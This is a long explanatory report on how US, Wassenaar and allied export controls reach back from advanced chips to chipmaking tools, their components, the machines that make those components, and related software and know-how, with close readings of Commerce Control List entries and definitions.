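# Export Controls on the Equipment and Parts Used to Build Chipmaking Tools

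## How chipmaking tools are built and how export control lists work

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments control weapons and also "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Semiconductor manufacturing equipment, the machines that process, measure and inspect silicon wafers in a chip factory, counts as dual-use. Western governments first restricted its sale during the Cold War. Since 2019 the United States has gone much further, and has persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales too, to keep China from producing the most advanced chips.

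A country that cannot buy chipmaking tools can try to build them, so the governments that restrict the tools also restrict parts, software, know-how and production equipment that a Chinese toolmaker would need. Some controlled items are therefore used to make other controlled items, an arrangement that can be called "recursive control", though no statute uses the term. To follow the rules, a reader needs to know roughly how a chipmaking tool is built and how a control list describes it.

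### The main kinds of tool

In a chip factory, or fab, a series of machines adds and removes material on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, until it carries complete circuits. An advanced chip takes hundreds of steps and dozens of distinct machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an overview from IAPS, a think tank that favours the controls. The machines account for 70 to 80 percent of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab. Single machines start at around $5–10 million, and the most expensive sell for nearly $400 million.

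Lithography machines print a pattern on the wafer by projecting light from a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating. Etching tools then remove the material that the printed pattern leaves exposed, usually with a plasma, an electrically charged gas. Deposition tools add films of metal or insulator, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time. Between these steps, other tools measure line widths and film thickness and look for defects. A wafer goes through this cycle many times and also passes through other machines, such as ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity.

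A few firms in three countries supply most of these machines. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan lead in etching and deposition, KLA in the United States leads in measurement, and the Dutch company ASML leads in lithography.

These firms buy many of the parts in their machines from other companies, and regulators often define an advanced tool by its components. For example, the eCFR, the online text of US federal regulations, lists a class of etching tool with three features: pulsed radio-frequency power, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least twenty separately adjustable temperature elements. Each feature corresponds to a component that a specialist firm might make and sell separately.

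### Inside a lithography scanner

The most complicated chipmaking tool is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner, which prints with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Only ASML makes it. Winston reports in the newsletter *Frontier* that ASML delivered 48 EUV systems in 2025, had total sales of €32.7 billion, and listed 5,100 suppliers in its annual report. The market research firm TrendForce says one machine has roughly 100,000 parts and the newest version, known as High-NA, is priced above $350 million. High-NA optics gather light over a wider angle, so they print finer detail. Moving one machine to a customer takes 40 freight containers, three cargo planes and 20 trucks.

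Air and glass both absorb light at 13.5 nanometres, so the whole light path has to run through a vacuum, and mirrors have to replace the lenses used in older scanners. Each mirror reflects at most 70 percent of the light that strikes it. Winston counts about eleven reflections between source and wafer, so at most about 2 percent of the light (0.7 to the eleventh power) reaches the wafer. Slightly less reflective mirrors would therefore greatly reduce the light at the wafer, and the fab would print fewer wafers an hour.

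The light source makes up for the loss with high power. A laser strikes tiny droplets of molten tin about 60,000 times a second, turning the tin into a plasma that gives off EUV light. According to Lightsource's *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country*, the source delayed EUV for years, and ASML bought its maker, Cymer of San Diego, in 2013 to get control of the problem. The laser comes from TRUMPF, a firm in Ditzingen, Germany. TRUMPF (2025) scheduled the first deliveries of a new high-energy model to ASML for 2026.

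Zeiss, also German, makes the optics, as it has for ASML since the 1980s. ASML took a 24.9 percent stake in Zeiss's semiconductor arm in 2016. TrendForce describes an EUV optical system from Zeiss as 1.5 metres tall, weighing 3.5 tons and containing more than 35,000 parts, so this one component of the scanner is more complex than most finished machines.

Two moving platforms, called stages, carry the mask and the wafer in opposite directions during exposure. Each new layer of the pattern has to align with the one below with an error of less than a nanometre, so control electronics continuously read the stages' positions and correct their motion. Vacuum vessels and pumps surround these parts. VDL and other Dutch engineering firms supply vessels and mechanical modules, and ASML assembles the machine in Veldhoven. Lightsource, which lists these suppliers, sees no commodity substitute for the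 TRUMPF laser, while much of the Dutch module work depends on decades of joint development rather than on a single irreplaceable product.

### Following a mirror back

A scanner mirror starts as a block of glass or ceramic that barely expands with heat. The optics maker grinds it to a non-spherical shape, then polishes it until the remaining errors measure fractions of a nanometre. Ordinary polishing pads cannot reach that finish over a curved surface, so the last passes use a machine that removes material spot by spot, for example with a beam of ions or a fluid that stiffens in a magnetic field.

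A polished blank reflects almost no EUV light, so another machine coats it with several dozen alternating pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, each pair about seven nanometres thick. Each boundary between layers reflects a little light, and with the right spacing these reflections reinforce one another, which brings the mirror's reflectivity to nearly 70 percent. Instruments check the surface before, during and after polishing, because the polishing machine can correct only errors that have been located.

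Making the mirror therefore requires at least three other kinds of equipment, each with its own makers and parts. A polishing machine needs guideways, spindles and sensors that measure the position of each axis, and the suppliers of those parts need precision machine tools. QED Technologies of Rochester, New York, sells magnetic-fluid polishing machines on the open market. Optics makers also build some of their equipment in-house, and this equipment never crosses a border as a product.

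The tiers also overlap, and the supply chain loops back on itself. A laser instrument that measures distance to a fraction of a nanometre can check a mirror in the optics workshop, and a similar instrument can track the stage inside the finished scanner. The scanner's control electronics run on chips, which are made with chipmaking tools. Tracing a tool's inputs far enough back leads to more tools, and also to ordinary industrial goods, such as bearings and valves, that go into thousands of unrelated products.

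### Where the lists come from

Governments mostly control exports by list. Officials describe an item, usually with technical thresholds, and exporters need a licence to send anything that fits the description to certain places. For dual-use goods, the common source is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agrees on one list for munitions and another for dual-use goods and technologies. Its founding terms were adopted in July 1996, and its 42 participating states include Russia but not China.

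Each participating state writes the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list into its own law and decides its own licence applications; the Arrangement itself issues no licences. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) puts the Wassenaar entries into law for the whole European Union and binds every member state directly. It also includes entries from the Chemical Weapons Convention and from three groups that deal with chemical and biological, missile and nuclear technology.

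The Wassenaar Arrangement changes its lists only when all members agree, and IAPS sees Russia's membership as a limit on new controls. The results of the latest full meeting fit that view but do not prove it. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports revised entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, but none for chipmaking tools. The United States has therefore made its recent rules on those tools outside the Arrangement and sought matching rules from individual allies.

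The lists share one filing system. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) sorts items into numbered categories, with materials processing as Category 2 and electronics as Category 3. Within each category a letter marks the product group:

- A: the goods themselves, from whole systems down to the parts inside them
- B: the machines and instruments for making, testing and inspecting such goods
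- C: materials
- D: software
- E: technology, which in this field means technical knowledge such as drawings, process recipes and training

### Reading the US list

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An item is "subject to the EAR" when US export law applies to it, which can include goods outside the United States. BIS lists controlled items on the Commerce Control List (CCL), where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN).

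The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List (CCL) structure* explains how an entry's number describes the item. In 3B001, the main entry for chipmaking tools, the 3 stands for electronics and the B for production equipment. The last three digits fall between 000 and 099, which means the item is controlled for national security reasons. Last digits from 900 to 979 mark entries that the United States maintains with a smaller group of partners, and a number such as 3B991 marks one that only the United States maintains.

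Each entry on the control list gives one or more reasons for control, which the exporter looks up in a table of countries, the Commerce Country Chart. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the list and the chart together show whether a sale to any country needs a licence. If it does, and no standing exception covers it, the exporter applies to BIS, which decides on that transaction.

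For the newest chipmaking tools, BIS mostly specifies the destinations in the entry itself instead of using the chart. Entry 3B001 now has three kinds of licence requirement. Some older paragraphs, such as those on certain ion implanters, still follow the chart. Two types of advanced dry-etching tool and certain EUV masks need a licence for export to any country, with exceptions for some partner countries. Most deposition tools in the entry, and the items in several other paragraphs, need one only for Macau or "a destination specified in Country Group D:5". IAPS's summary that any export of these advanced machines needs a licence is therefore too broad, because a deposition tool that needs a licence for Shanghai may not need one for Dresden.

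Country Group D:5 lists the places under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* includes China in the group, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Venezuela and others. Macau is not included, so the tool entries name it separately. The State Department decides which places are under an arms embargo, and its list prevails if D:5 differs from it, so membership can change without any decision about chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) removed Cambodia in February 2026 after the White House lifted the embargo there. A rule that refers to D:5 covers China without naming it, and would stop covering China if the embargo ended.

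Many goods subject to the EAR fit no entry on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security designates these as EAR99. An exporter can ship most EAR99 items to most countries without a licence. US law can still require one because of who the customer is, as with the restricted firms on the Entity List, or how the customer will use the goods, including to develop chipmaking tools.

BIS has built the present US regime on chipmaking tools mainly through rules of four dates, three of which appear with their Federal Register references in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025):

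- October 2022: BIS issued the rule on 7 October, and the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, published it on 13 October.
- October 2023: the Federal Register published the revised tool rule on 25 October.
- April 2024: BIS issued a further amending rule.
- December 2024: the Federal Register published the next set on 5 December.

### How far back the list already goes

In Category 3, chips are in product group A and the machines that make them are in product group B, so a government that restricts a scanner is already restricting a means of production. This practice is older than Wassenaar's founding terms, which date from 1996. A British list from 1994, *3B Test, Inspection and Production Equipment*, covers equipment for making semiconductor devices "and specially designed components and accessories therefor".

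The heading of 3B001 uses almost the same words today, and their position matters. Under BIS's reading rules, when a heading refers to its list of items, anything named after that reference is controlled in addition to the items on the list. A scanner mirror can therefore fall under 3B001 even though no paragraph mentions mirrors, provided it is "specially designed", a term the EAR defines at length. Groups D and E add controls on software and technology for developing or producing the machines.

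The classification system has no separate letter for equipment used to make group B equipment. When the US list covers such equipment, it often does so under Category 2, materials processing. Officials wrote those entries with precision engineering in general in mind, and in several cases nuclear weapons.

| Step in production | Example | US entry |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | AI processor | 3A090 |
| Tool | EUV scanner | 3B001 |
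| Component of the tool | Projection mirror | 3B001, if "specially designed" |
| Machine that makes the component | Ion-beam polishing machine | 2B002 |
| Part of that machine | Rotary position sensor | 2B006 |

Coverage in the lower rows depends on the machine's performance, regardless of what its owner plans to make with it. According to the eCFR, 2B002 covers computer-controlled machines that finish non-spherical optics to a form better than 1 micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) and a roughness below 100 nanometres, with four or more coordinated axes and one of five named processes, including ion beams. A scanner mirror needs a finish hundreds of times finer than either figure, so any machine that can make one easily meets both thresholds. The number of axes can then decide whether the machine is covered. In 2011 QED Technologies released a magnetic-fluid polisher with fewer axes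 of motion for optics up to 100 millimetres across, and Laser Focus World's *QED Technologies polishing system for small optics earns EAR99 classification* (2011) reported that it could be exported without a licence.

The controls fit coating equipment less well. One paragraph of 2B005 covers sputtering machines, which knock atoms off a target so that they settle on a surface, if they can deposit at least 15 micrometres an hour at a certain current density. The full reflective stack on an EUV mirror is only about 0.3 micrometres thick, so a machine at that threshold would finish it in little more than a minute. Makers of such mirrors want slow, even layers, and their ideal coater could well fall below the limit. The controls describe measuring instruments more tightly. 2B006 covers laser systems that resolve 0.2 nanometres and whose uncertainty, in nanometres, is no more than 1.6 plus the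 measured length in millimetres divided by 2,000, which is 1.85 nanometres over half a metre.

The list has fewer controls on less specialised parts. Bellows-sealed valves, which keep gas and vacuum lines from leaking, are common in chipmaking tools and in many other plants. Their CCL entry, 2A999, requires a licence only for North Korea. It therefore doesn't restrict the sale of a standard valve to a Chinese toolmaker, but selling the same firm a valve that counts as "specially designed" for a listed etching machine would require a licence.

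## Why controls reach back to the making of tools

The case for recursive control is that a country unable to buy advanced chips can try to make them, so a lasting ban on chips must also cover the tools used to make them. By the same reasoning, a lasting ban on tools must cover what toolmakers need, including experienced engineers.

US officials have made both parts of this argument. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), they justified controls on tools by arguing that "indigenous production is another means to obtain" advanced chips. They said they were going further because China had responded to the earlier controls by paying for semiconductor research, building facilities to serve as alternative suppliers and funding Chinese toolmakers. They also wrote that Chinese leaders had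 sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades. If so, the ambition predates the controls, though they may have made it more urgent.

### Keystone equipment

Much of this reasoning dates from 1976, when the Defense Department worried that the Soviet Union was putting American technology to military use. J. Fred Bucy, executive vice president of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, chaired a task force of industry executives and officials on the problem. Gordon Moore of Intel sat on its semiconductor subcommittee. The task force's report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), is usually called the Bucy report.

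Its four subcommittees, on airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, all concluded that a rival gains more from learning to design and make a product than from owning it. They found that taking a finished product apart rarely revealed how its maker currently produced it. They ranked 17 ways of passing on technology, with turnkey factories at the top and trade exhibits at the bottom. Processing equipment ranked in between, and it ranked higher if the seller supplied know-how with it.

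Some equipment mattered much more than the rest because it was unique, and the task force called it "keystone" equipment. If a production line needs twenty machines and nineteen are general-purpose models that anyone can buy, whether the line runs depends on the twentieth, so that is the one to control. According to the task force, computer-controlled machines for processing, inspection and testing were often keystone equipment.

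Bucy's group wanted to use this idea to shorten the control list. It proposed tightly controlling know-how and keystone machines and releasing most finished products. Licensing officials received more than 200 requests a day, of which 20 to 25 concerned communist countries, and they finished only about a third of those within three weeks. The task force thought officials spent far too much of their time on harmless sales. The US government has since accepted the argument for controlling production but not the proposal to release most finished products. It now restricts advanced chips, the tools that make them and many of the inputs used to build those tools.

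The task force also thought controls could only buy lead time, which it called extremely perishable. Where two countries were improving the same technology step by step, it expected the gap to narrow whatever the leader did, because the follower learned both from its own work and from the general spread of knowledge. It recommended refusing exports outright only for the key elements of a "revolutionary" advance, meaning one that broke with existing practice. EUV lithography looks like such an advance, unlike most vacuum valves.

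Congress wrote the scheme into law three years later. The U.S. Congress' *Export Administration Act of 1979* (1979) required the Secretary of Defense to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies, with emphasis on three categories that follow the Bucy report almost word for word, including "keystone manufacturing, inspection, and test equipment". An item qualified only if the target countries lacked it and getting it would permit a significant advance in one of their military systems. Another section barred controls on goods that foreign firms sold without restriction in significant quantities and comparable quality, unless the President found that dropping the controls would harm national security or foreign policy. The Defense Department's list still came to cover numerous goods and technologies, although Bucy had intended a narrower one. Congress repealed most of the Act in August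 2018, as the U.S. Code's *Export Administration* chapter records, and replaced it with the Export Control Reform Act, under which BIS now works.

### Centrifuges and missiles

Governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have long controlled production equipment too. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting states, keeps two control lists. Its *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* contain a "trigger list" of items made for nuclear use, including gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, and their main parts. Its *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) cover ordinary industrial goods that could make "a major contribution" to a bomb or to a fuel plant outside international inspection. These goods include flow-forming machines, which press metal into the thin, seamless tubes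 that a centrifuge rotor needs, and equipment for assembling rotors. The controls run from enriched uranium back to the centrifuge, its rotor and the machine that shapes the rotor.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), another informal group of states, does the same for rockets and drones. Its *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) includes moulds, dies, jigs and test gear specially designed for making missiles in "production equipment". Each government makes its own licensing decisions under common guidelines, which are stricter on factories than on missiles (MTCR, 2017). Members can make exceptions to their strong presumption against exporting a system that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, but they do not authorise exports of the facilities for producing one.

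These precedents show that governments can agree to control production equipment, but are a weaker guide to how such controls will work for chips. Hardly anyone outside uranium enrichment needs a centrifuge rotor, so an order for one reveals its purpose. According to the US nuclear export regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, some stationary centrifuge parts are easy to make from common materials, but an enrichment plant needs so many that the quantity is an important clue to the end use. A firm that receives a large Chinese order for vacuum valves learns much less about their end use, because chip factories, display makers and solar-cell plants all buy them in bulk. The nuclear regime is also backed by international inspectors, and no comparable body inspects Chinese toolmakers.

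### What BIS gave as its reasons

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed a licence requirement on items sent to China for use in developing or producing chipmaking tools. BIS gave its fullest defence of the requirement a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), which responded to 43 public comments. Many commenters called the requirement too broad. BIS agreed and narrowed it, but kept the core because continued Chinese toolmaking "would erode the effectiveness" of its controls on factories that make advanced chips. It wrote that the overarching purpose was to "inhibit the indigenization" of front-end equipment, the machines that build circuits on the wafer. BIS argued that the controls on factories would become obsolete if Chinese firms could supply these machines. It also wrote that the requirement would hold back an independent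 Chinese toolmaking "ecosystem" more broadly.

One commenter thought the result inconsistent because an American firm could ship a finished tool of an older type to an ordinary Chinese factory without a licence, but needed one to ship a component for building the same type of tool in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it intended this, since selling finished equipment does not advance Chinese toolmaking. The Bucy task force had made much the same distinction between owning a product and being able to make it. A finished machine adds capacity to one factory, which must still buy its next machine from abroad, whereas a firm that learns to build the machine can supply every factory in the country.

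### The dispute over tools for older chips

Commenters complained mainly because most inputs to toolmaking are also used to produce older chips, which China may make without restriction. Less advanced tools have their own entries on the US list, 3B991 and 3B992, and before October 2022 they generally needed no licence for China. They still need none when they go to a factory that makes only older chips. Commenters asked why Washington should stop Chinese firms from building such tools, arguing that making tools used only for older chips does not bring China closer to making advanced ones. One complained that BIS had separated the rule from the end use it was worried about, because a supplier could need a licence for a part even if the finished tool needed none for use in a factory making older chips.

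One commenter also raised a practical objection. It thought US allies were very unlikely ever to restrict the making of such common equipment, and pointed out that the tools and the items used to make them were already widely available in China. If so, the controls would reduce American suppliers' sales without doing much harm to Chinese toolmakers. A company that exports parts and technology for building crystal pullers, the machines that grow the silicon from which wafers are cut, told BIS that it had already put all its exports on hold and that its engineers had been told to stop work.

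The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered that many front-end tools are "node-agnostic", meaning the same machine can process wafers for both old and new chips. Many steps in an advanced factory do not need the newest equipment, so if Chinese firms could freely build all older tools, they could supply a good part of an advanced production line. For that reason, BIS refused to draw the line by technology level, though it did narrow the items and end uses that the rule covered. It invited commenters to name front-end tools that serve only older chips, and left open the possibility of excluding them.

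BIS did not say how many listed tools serve both kinds of factory, so the evidence on this point is thin. The same rule shows that BIS can sort finished tools by generation when it has the facts. It dropped a control on machines that deposit thin cobalt layers after a commenter explained that factories had used them for more than a decade on older chips, such as 65-nanometre ones. Parts are harder to sort, because the same pump or power supply can go into an old or a new design. The Defense Science Board wrote that a country that receives know-how "gains a competence which serves as a base for many subsequent gains", and a firm that builds an older etching tool is in a better position to attempt a newer one. These points favour BIS. Its answer on availability was much weaker, since it replied only that it gives priority to coordinating controls with other governments. If a Chinese toolmaker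 can already buy a part at home, a US licence requirement does not keep the part from it, however useful the part may be for advanced chips.

### When another step back adds anything

A control placed one tier further back in the supply chain has an effect only if three conditions hold. First, few firms must supply the item, and all of them must answer to governments that will restrict it. Second, the item must take a long time to replace. Third, sellers must be able to tell the item, or the order, from ordinary trade.

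The United States has adjusted its controls as foreign supply has changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security lifted a control on one class of plasma etching tools in 2015 because firms in countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement were selling them. When it restored controls on etching in 2023, it limited them to more precise equipment that, by its account, only firms in member countries supply. It also adopted a policy of generally approving licences where a foreign product outside US jurisdiction does the same job.

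Controls delay a replacement tool mainly by slowing work on the part that takes longest to replace. Suppose a Chinese scanner project needs ten years to master the optics, six for the light source and three for the valves, with separate teams working at the same time. The scanner is ready in year ten. A control that stretches the work on valves from three years to five doesn't delay the scanner, but a control on polishing machines that stretches the optics from ten years to twelve delays it by two. In practice the teams compete for engineers and money, so slowing a faster part can still cause some delay. According to IAPS, ASML spent 17 years and €6 billion commercialising EUV lithography. A follower might need less time and money, since it knows from the start that the method works.

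These conditions can fail within two steps back from the scanner mirror. The mirror meets all three. The machine that polishes it meets them less well, because other optics makers buy such machines and a determined workshop can build its own. A control on the bearings inside that machine would obstruct a lot of ordinary trade and probably not delay any scanners.

The argument for upstream control contains none of these limits. When a government bans exports of an item, the buyer has a reason to make it, which gives the government a reason to ban exports of whatever goes into making it. This reasoning applies to bearings as much as to scanners. Governments have to decide where to stop based on facts about each item, which differ from part to part and change as new suppliers appear.

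In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited its toolmaking rule to items on the control list. It removed unlisted items, known as EAR99, such as screws and tubing, citing their availability from multiple sources. It did not limit how many production steps could separate an export from a restricted chip factory. One commenter asked whether an exporter needed a licence for an item that goes into a foreign product, which helps to make a second foreign product, which ends up in a restricted chip factory. BIS answered that the exporter did, if it knew at the time where the item was ultimately going.

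## How control lists word their coverage of parts and production equipment

A supplier needs to classify a valve before it knows who will buy it, so it has to rely mostly on the wording of the list entry. The US list uses a small set of phrases to cover parts, production machines, software and know-how, and slight differences between these phrases can decide whether a part needs a licence for China. The Dutch, Japanese and EU lists have counterparts for several of the phrases, with their own rules.

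### The heading of 3B001

As of 12 August 2026, entry 3B001 in the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* covers "Equipment for the manufacturing of semiconductor devices, materials, or related equipment". The words "as follows" come next and refer to paragraphs .a to .r, so a machine that makes "related equipment" falls under 3B001 only if it also matches one of those paragraphs.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added "related equipment" to the entry's heading, but the rule's explanation words the change differently from the regulation itself. According to the explanation, BIS added "and equipment for manufacturing semiconductor manufacturing equipment" to reflect the entry's wider scope. The amended regulation reads "or related equipment" instead. The explanation's phrase is a fair description of recursive control, but only the regulation has legal force. The mismatch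 probably changes no product's status, since "as follows" would limit either version to the items listed.

The heading then adds "specially designed" components and accessories "therefor", as the British list of 1994 did, but not parts. In the EAR, a component is an assembly that works inside a larger product, while a part is a single piece that nobody would normally take apart. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain that an entry without the word "parts" does not control parts in general, though it may name a particular one. A pump made for a listed etching machine can therefore fall under 3B001, but a one-piece ceramic ring made for that machine's chamber ordinarily cannot. A scanner mirror with its mount, sensors and actuators is an assembly, but a supplier could argue that the bare coated blank is a single part, which only the separate entries on optics could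 control.

### Machines that make other listed items

A pellicle is a thin film that sits a few millimetres in front of a mask and keeps dust out of focus. An EUV mask reflects light, so the light crosses the film twice, and a film that transmits 90 percent on each pass leaves only 81 percent. Paragraph .l of 3B001 covers EUV pellicles. The full text of paragraph .m is "Equipment for manufacturing 'EUV' pellicles". It sets no performance figure and does not include the phrase "designed for", which appears in the paragraphs on either side of the pellicle entries. Paragraph .m plainly covers a machine built only to make pellicles, but it is much less clear whether it covers a general-purpose furnace that a pellicle maker happens to use.

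With this paragraph, a single entry covers several steps of production. The scanner prints the chip, the pellicle protects the scanner's mask, and a machine makes the pellicle. The word "therefor" in the heading adds components "specially designed" for that machine, but not the machine tools that shape those components. A separate entry, 3D992, covers software for developing or producing the pellicle-making machine.

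BIS's controls cover almost the entire supply chain for EUV masks. Paragraph .j lists mask blanks with a molybdenum and silicon reflector, .k the equipment that deposits the reflector, .f.3 the beam machines that write patterns on masks, and .q the finished EUV masks. A companion entry, 3B002, lists machines that inspect EUV blanks and patterned masks.

No paragraph of 3B001 names the equipment that grinds, polishes or coats the scanner's projection mirrors. Paragraph .k covers equipment for depositing a multilayer reflector "for 'EUV' masks", so it doesn't cover a coater designed only for mirrors, even though that coater deposits the same kind of stack. The remaining entry that might cover it is 2B005, the general entry for coating machines.

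Paragraph .e covers robotic systems that pass wafers between process tools in a vacuum, if makers can connect more than two different kinds of listed tool to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security rule of October 2023 counted only the tools in .b and part of .a, which are implanters and some equipment for growing crystal layers. The current text also counts the etching tools in .c and the deposition tools in .d, so a handling system can now fall under the entry without any change to the system itself.

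### Whether a photomask is equipment

Commenters on the October 2022 rule asked whether BIS meant to treat masks as equipment. One wrote that photomasks are not "parts", "components" or "equipment", so the new end-use rule on toolmaking should not require US suppliers to get a licence to ship materials to mask makers in China. A mask looks more like a stencil than a machine, and a factory uses it up over time.

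The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a photomask is "equipment" under the EAR. It reasoned that entry 3B991 covers equipment for making electronic parts and materials, and one of the entry's paragraphs names "finished masks", so the list already counts them as equipment. This is a sound reading of the text, though it relies on where earlier drafters listed masks and hardly at all on what a mask is.

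BIS instead gave the commenters the result they wanted by excluding masks (also called reticles) and mask blanks from the end-use rule, because nobody uses masks to develop or produce chipmaking tools. A supplier may still need a licence if the masks will go to a factory making advanced chips. If a mask is equipment, the heading's clause on components and accessories applies to it, and a machine that writes masks is equipment for making equipment.

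### Software, know-how and upgrades

The software and technology entries rely mainly on three defined terms. "Development" covers the stages before serial production, such as design and prototypes. "Production" covers every manufacturing stage, including assembly and testing. "Use" means operating, installing, maintaining, repairing and overhauling. A maker of chip-testing machines asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to classify its products as "use" equipment, since they check chips that already exist. BIS refused because the definition of "production" expressly includes testing.

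Entry 3D001 covers software "specially designed" for developing or producing many of the machines in group B, and 3E001 covers the matching technology. BIS has moved these controls to parallel entries, 3D992 and 3E992, for the newest tool paragraphs. A separate entry, 3D002, covers software for running most of the tool types in 3B001. The control on know-how can be wider than the control on the machine, which fits the Bucy task force's emphasis on know-how. For example, the older ion implanters in 3B001 come under a column of the country chart that leaves out close allies, while the technology for building them comes under a column that covers nearly every country.

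Until 2023, entry 3E001 also controlled technology for certain software in 3D001 for producing chips and tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security deleted that clause because, it said, technology for software is "simply source code", which the list already treats as software. The agency decided in December 2024 that a licence key that unlocks a program has the same classification as the program, and that a key that unlocks a machine falls under the matching software entry, so a firm can't avoid the control by shipping the software first and the key later.

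Some entries define the add-ons they cover by their effect on a machine. Paragraph .f.6 of 3B001 covers goods "designed or modified" to make an immersion scanner, which prints through a layer of water, exceed the entry's limits for fineness and alignment. A paragraph of 3B993 covers goods that raise the output of listed scanners by more than 1 percent, and 3D993 covers software that does the same. These paragraphs do not use the term "specially designed", so suppliers cannot rely on its exclusions.

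### The broad entries and the newer ones

Entry 3B991 covers equipment for making electronic parts, components and materials that 3B001, 3B993 and 3B994 do not cover. Entry 3B992 does the same for test and inspection equipment. Many of their thresholds date from much older technology. 3B991 covers lithography machines that can print features under 2.5 micrometres, a limit about 50 times coarser than the 45-nanometre limit in 3B001. One note exempts certain optical mask-making machines that were on sale before 1 January 1980. 3B991 also lists crystal pullers and clean-room filters.

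Both headings also cover "specially designed" parts, components and accessories, so they cover more of what goes into an old tool than 3B001 covers of a new one. The two entries are subject only to anti-terrorism controls, which do not apply to China, so they matter mainly because the end-use rule on Chinese toolmaking refers to them by number.

BIS created 3B993 and 3B994 in the December 2024 rule. A comparison of the October 2023 text with the current one shows that 3B993 took over several paragraphs from 3B001, including the one on immersion scanners with an alignment error between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres. It also covers less advanced versions of some tools that remain in 3B001. For etching tools with pulsed power, the limit for the gas valves is 500 milliseconds instead of 300, and the wafer holder must have at least 10 temperature elements instead of 20.

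Entry 3B994 lists only some ion implanters and optical instruments for measuring films and fine structures, although its heading refers broadly to equipment "that enables 'advanced-node integrated circuit' production". A note limits the entry to equipment for volume production, such as machines that accept a standard wafer carrier, which leaves out many laboratory instruments. The entry also covers components and accessories but does not mention parts. It carries regional-stability controls as well as anti-terrorism controls, which affects the status of components that several kinds of tool share.

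### "Designed for" and "capable of"

If an entry covers machines "capable of" a process, the classifier has to find out what a machine can do, including things nobody has tried with it. If the entry says "designed for", the classifier looks at what the maker built the machine to do, and can use specifications, test records and sales material as evidence. "Designed for" appears in the entries without the quotation marks that indicate a defined term, so its ordinary meaning applies.

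The October 2022 controls described equipment by what it was "capable of" doing. One paragraph covered chemical vapour deposition equipment "capable of" filling gaps with cobalt or tungsten, with any remaining void measuring 3 nanometres or less. A commenter pointed out that factories had used this kind of tungsten deposition for more than two decades, on chips of the 90-nanometre generation and older. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that "capable of" could unintentionally cover equipment for older logic chips. In 2023 it changed many entries to "designed for", saying it wanted to base the controls on "the designed performance of the equipment". The deposition paragraph now covers equipment designed for cobalt fill, or for a selective kind of tungsten fill that grows from the bottom up.

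The change favours suppliers of older tools but leaves a gap in the controls. Another commenter told BIS that techniques such as double patterning, in which a factory prints one layer in two passes, let equipment intended for large features produce smaller ones. Under the "designed for" wording, such a machine stays outside the entry however small the features its owner makes with it. BIS narrowed the gap slightly by adding "or modified" to some paragraphs, which covers machines rebuilt for the controlled process.

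Lithography shows a way to keep "capability" without the uncertainty. Paragraph .f.1.b of 3B001 still requires a "capability" to print features of 45 nanometres or less, but a technical note fixes how to calculate it:

minimum resolvable feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. For a 193-nanometre immersion scanner with an aperture of 1.35, the formula gives 35.7 nanometres, which is under the limit. For a dry scanner with an aperture of 0.93, it gives 51.9 nanometres, which is over. A scanner at this wavelength needs an aperture above about 1.07 to meet the criterion, and a lens working in air cannot exceed 1, so in practice the formula separates immersion scanners from dry ones. Double patterning does not change the result, because it changes neither the wavelength nor the aperture.

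### "Specially designed" as a procedure

Section 772.1 of the EAR, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2017), defines many of the terms that the control list puts in quotation marks, including "specially designed". The present definition of that term took effect on 15 October 2013 and, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014), applies wherever an entry uses the term to set its scope. The definition first covers a wide range of items and then excludes many of them.

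An item is caught by the definition of "specially designed" if it meets either of two tests. Under paragraph (a)(1), it must have properties, as a result of its development, that are "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance or function in the entry. This test applies mainly to materials and whole machines, such as a machine "specially designed" for mask making, and it is the entire definition for them. Paragraph (a)(2) is much broader. It catches any part, component, accessory, attachment or software for use in or with an item described on the control list, so on its own it would catch the screws in an etching machine.

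Paragraph (b) then releases a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software that meets any one of six conditions:

1. The government has already ruled that it falls outside the term. The Commerce, Defense and State departments must all agree to such a ruling.
2. It is a fastener or another minor piece that the definition names. The nearly identical definition in the arms export rules, which the eCFR prints, lists screws, washers, springs, wire and solder, among others.
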